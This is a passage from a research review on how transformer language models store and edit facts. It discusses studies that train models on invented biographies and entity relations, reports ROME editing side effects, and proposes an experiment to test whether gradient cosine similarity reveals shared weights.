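One-way access better describes the invented facts, because there is no sign of a second copy. Separate copies are more plausible for familiar facts, which training texts state in both orders. The influence results fit with separate copies, since the model seems to learn each direction mainly from texts in that order. Researchers could test for separate copies by removing the weights a model needs to complete "Paris is the capital of" and checking whether it can still complete "The capital of France is".

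### Models trained on invented facts

Researchers who invent facts can control how those facts are related. The fact-tracing benchmark FTRACE-SYNTH uses invented facts for fine-tuning, and other studies have trained entire models on them.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and none could be worked out from the others. They tested the model on sentence templates it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed just by reciting a sentence.

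When Zucchet and colleagues then trained the model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Further training on some of the original people did not cause this collapse. The model's attention patterns stayed very stable, and a small network without attention layers behaved similarly on a simpler recall task. The researchers therefore attribute most of the damage to changes in the MLP blocks.

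The old and new facts changed together even though they had no logical connection, but the old and new biographies did have the same kinds of attributes. A useful follow-up would test whether gradient cosines predict which old facts disappear first.

The study also suggests that the timing of gradient measurements matters. Early in training, the model had learned which birthplaces were common but not who was born where. Its performance plateaued while it developed the attention patterns that connect a person's name to the answer. Zucchet and colleagues argue that before these patterns exist, the error signals spread across irrelevant tokens instead of reaching the name. Gradient cosines from that stage would probably reflect the wording of the sentences more than the people in them.

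In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on facts that linked 200 invented entities through 50 relations. One version of the data spread the links evenly, while the other gave a few entities many links, as in the real world. After the models had learned about 99 percent of the facts, the researchers edited individual facts with ROME.

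In every model, more than 99 percent of the facts with the same relation as the edited fact stayed correct. The table shows how many facts about the edited fact's subject stayed correct.

| Links between entities | 6 layers | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 57% | 40% | 36% |
| Concentrated on a few entities | 48% | 25% | 17% |

The key matching in ROME's formula explains the contrast. The subject is always the first token in these models, so all facts about it have the same key at that position and receive the full edit.

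Some of the facts survived anyway. In all six models, the internal vectors of the relations in the facts that changed were more similar to the edited relation's, on average, than those in the facts that survived. In the six-layer model with evenly spread links, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for the facts that changed and 0.49 for those that survived. Representation similarity at the relation can thus provide information that the subject's key doesn't.

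*Representation Shattering in Transformers* also trained a model from scratch on a structured set of facts. Editing one fact distorted the internal vectors of other entities, including structure that the model needed to infer facts it had not seen.

Neither Zucchet and colleagues nor Takahashi and colleagues report gradient similarity in their main results. Their models would be good places to measure it, but knowing which facts a model has learned doesn't reveal which weights it uses for them.

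### The missing experiment

A direct test needs a model in which researchers have decided which facts share weights. They could train a transformer on one set of invented biographies until it can recall them, then freeze everything except the MLP blocks. Zucchet and colleagues found stable attention patterns, which suggests that the model could still learn about new people with the other weights frozen.

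Next, they would divide the MLP neurons into groups and assign each new fact to one group. Training on a fact would change only its group's weights. They would then switch off one group at a time. The model should fail to recall a fact when that fact's group is off, but still recall it when any other group is off. They would discard any facts that failed this check.

They could then compare pairs of facts with the same relation, the same sentence template and similar answer probabilities. The table shows when each pair should have a high gradient cosine.

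| | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same group of neurons | if the cosine reflects shared weights or shared answers | only if it reflects shared weights |
| Different groups of neurons | only if it reflects shared answers | in neither case |

If the average cosine is 0.6 for pairs with the same answer and 0.1 for pairs with different answers, regardless of group, it would depend only on whether the answers match and would not show how the facts are stored. If the average is 0.6 within groups and 0.1 between them, regardless of answer, that would be strong evidence that the cosine detects shared weights. The researchers should also report absolute values, because competing answers can make the cosine negative.

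The cosine should cover all the MLP weights, with every group switched on. If the researchers switched off the other groups while calculating a fact's gradient, facts in different groups would have a cosine of zero by construction. An untrained copy of the model would show how much similarity comes from the wording and architecture alone. The researchers could use the same pairs to compare GradSim with curvature-corrected cosines, loss correlations and internal vectors.

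Finally, the researchers would edit one fact in each pair and measure the change in the other. If GradSim predicted these changes well but failed to identify which facts share a group, it would be useful for predicting the side effects of edits but not for mapping where facts are stored.

Facts that researchers force into separate groups may not resemble facts in an ordinary model, so a good result here wouldn't guarantee that GradSim works elsewhere. A bad result would be more informative, because a measure that can't detect shared weights in such a simple case is unlikely to detect them in a large pretrained model.
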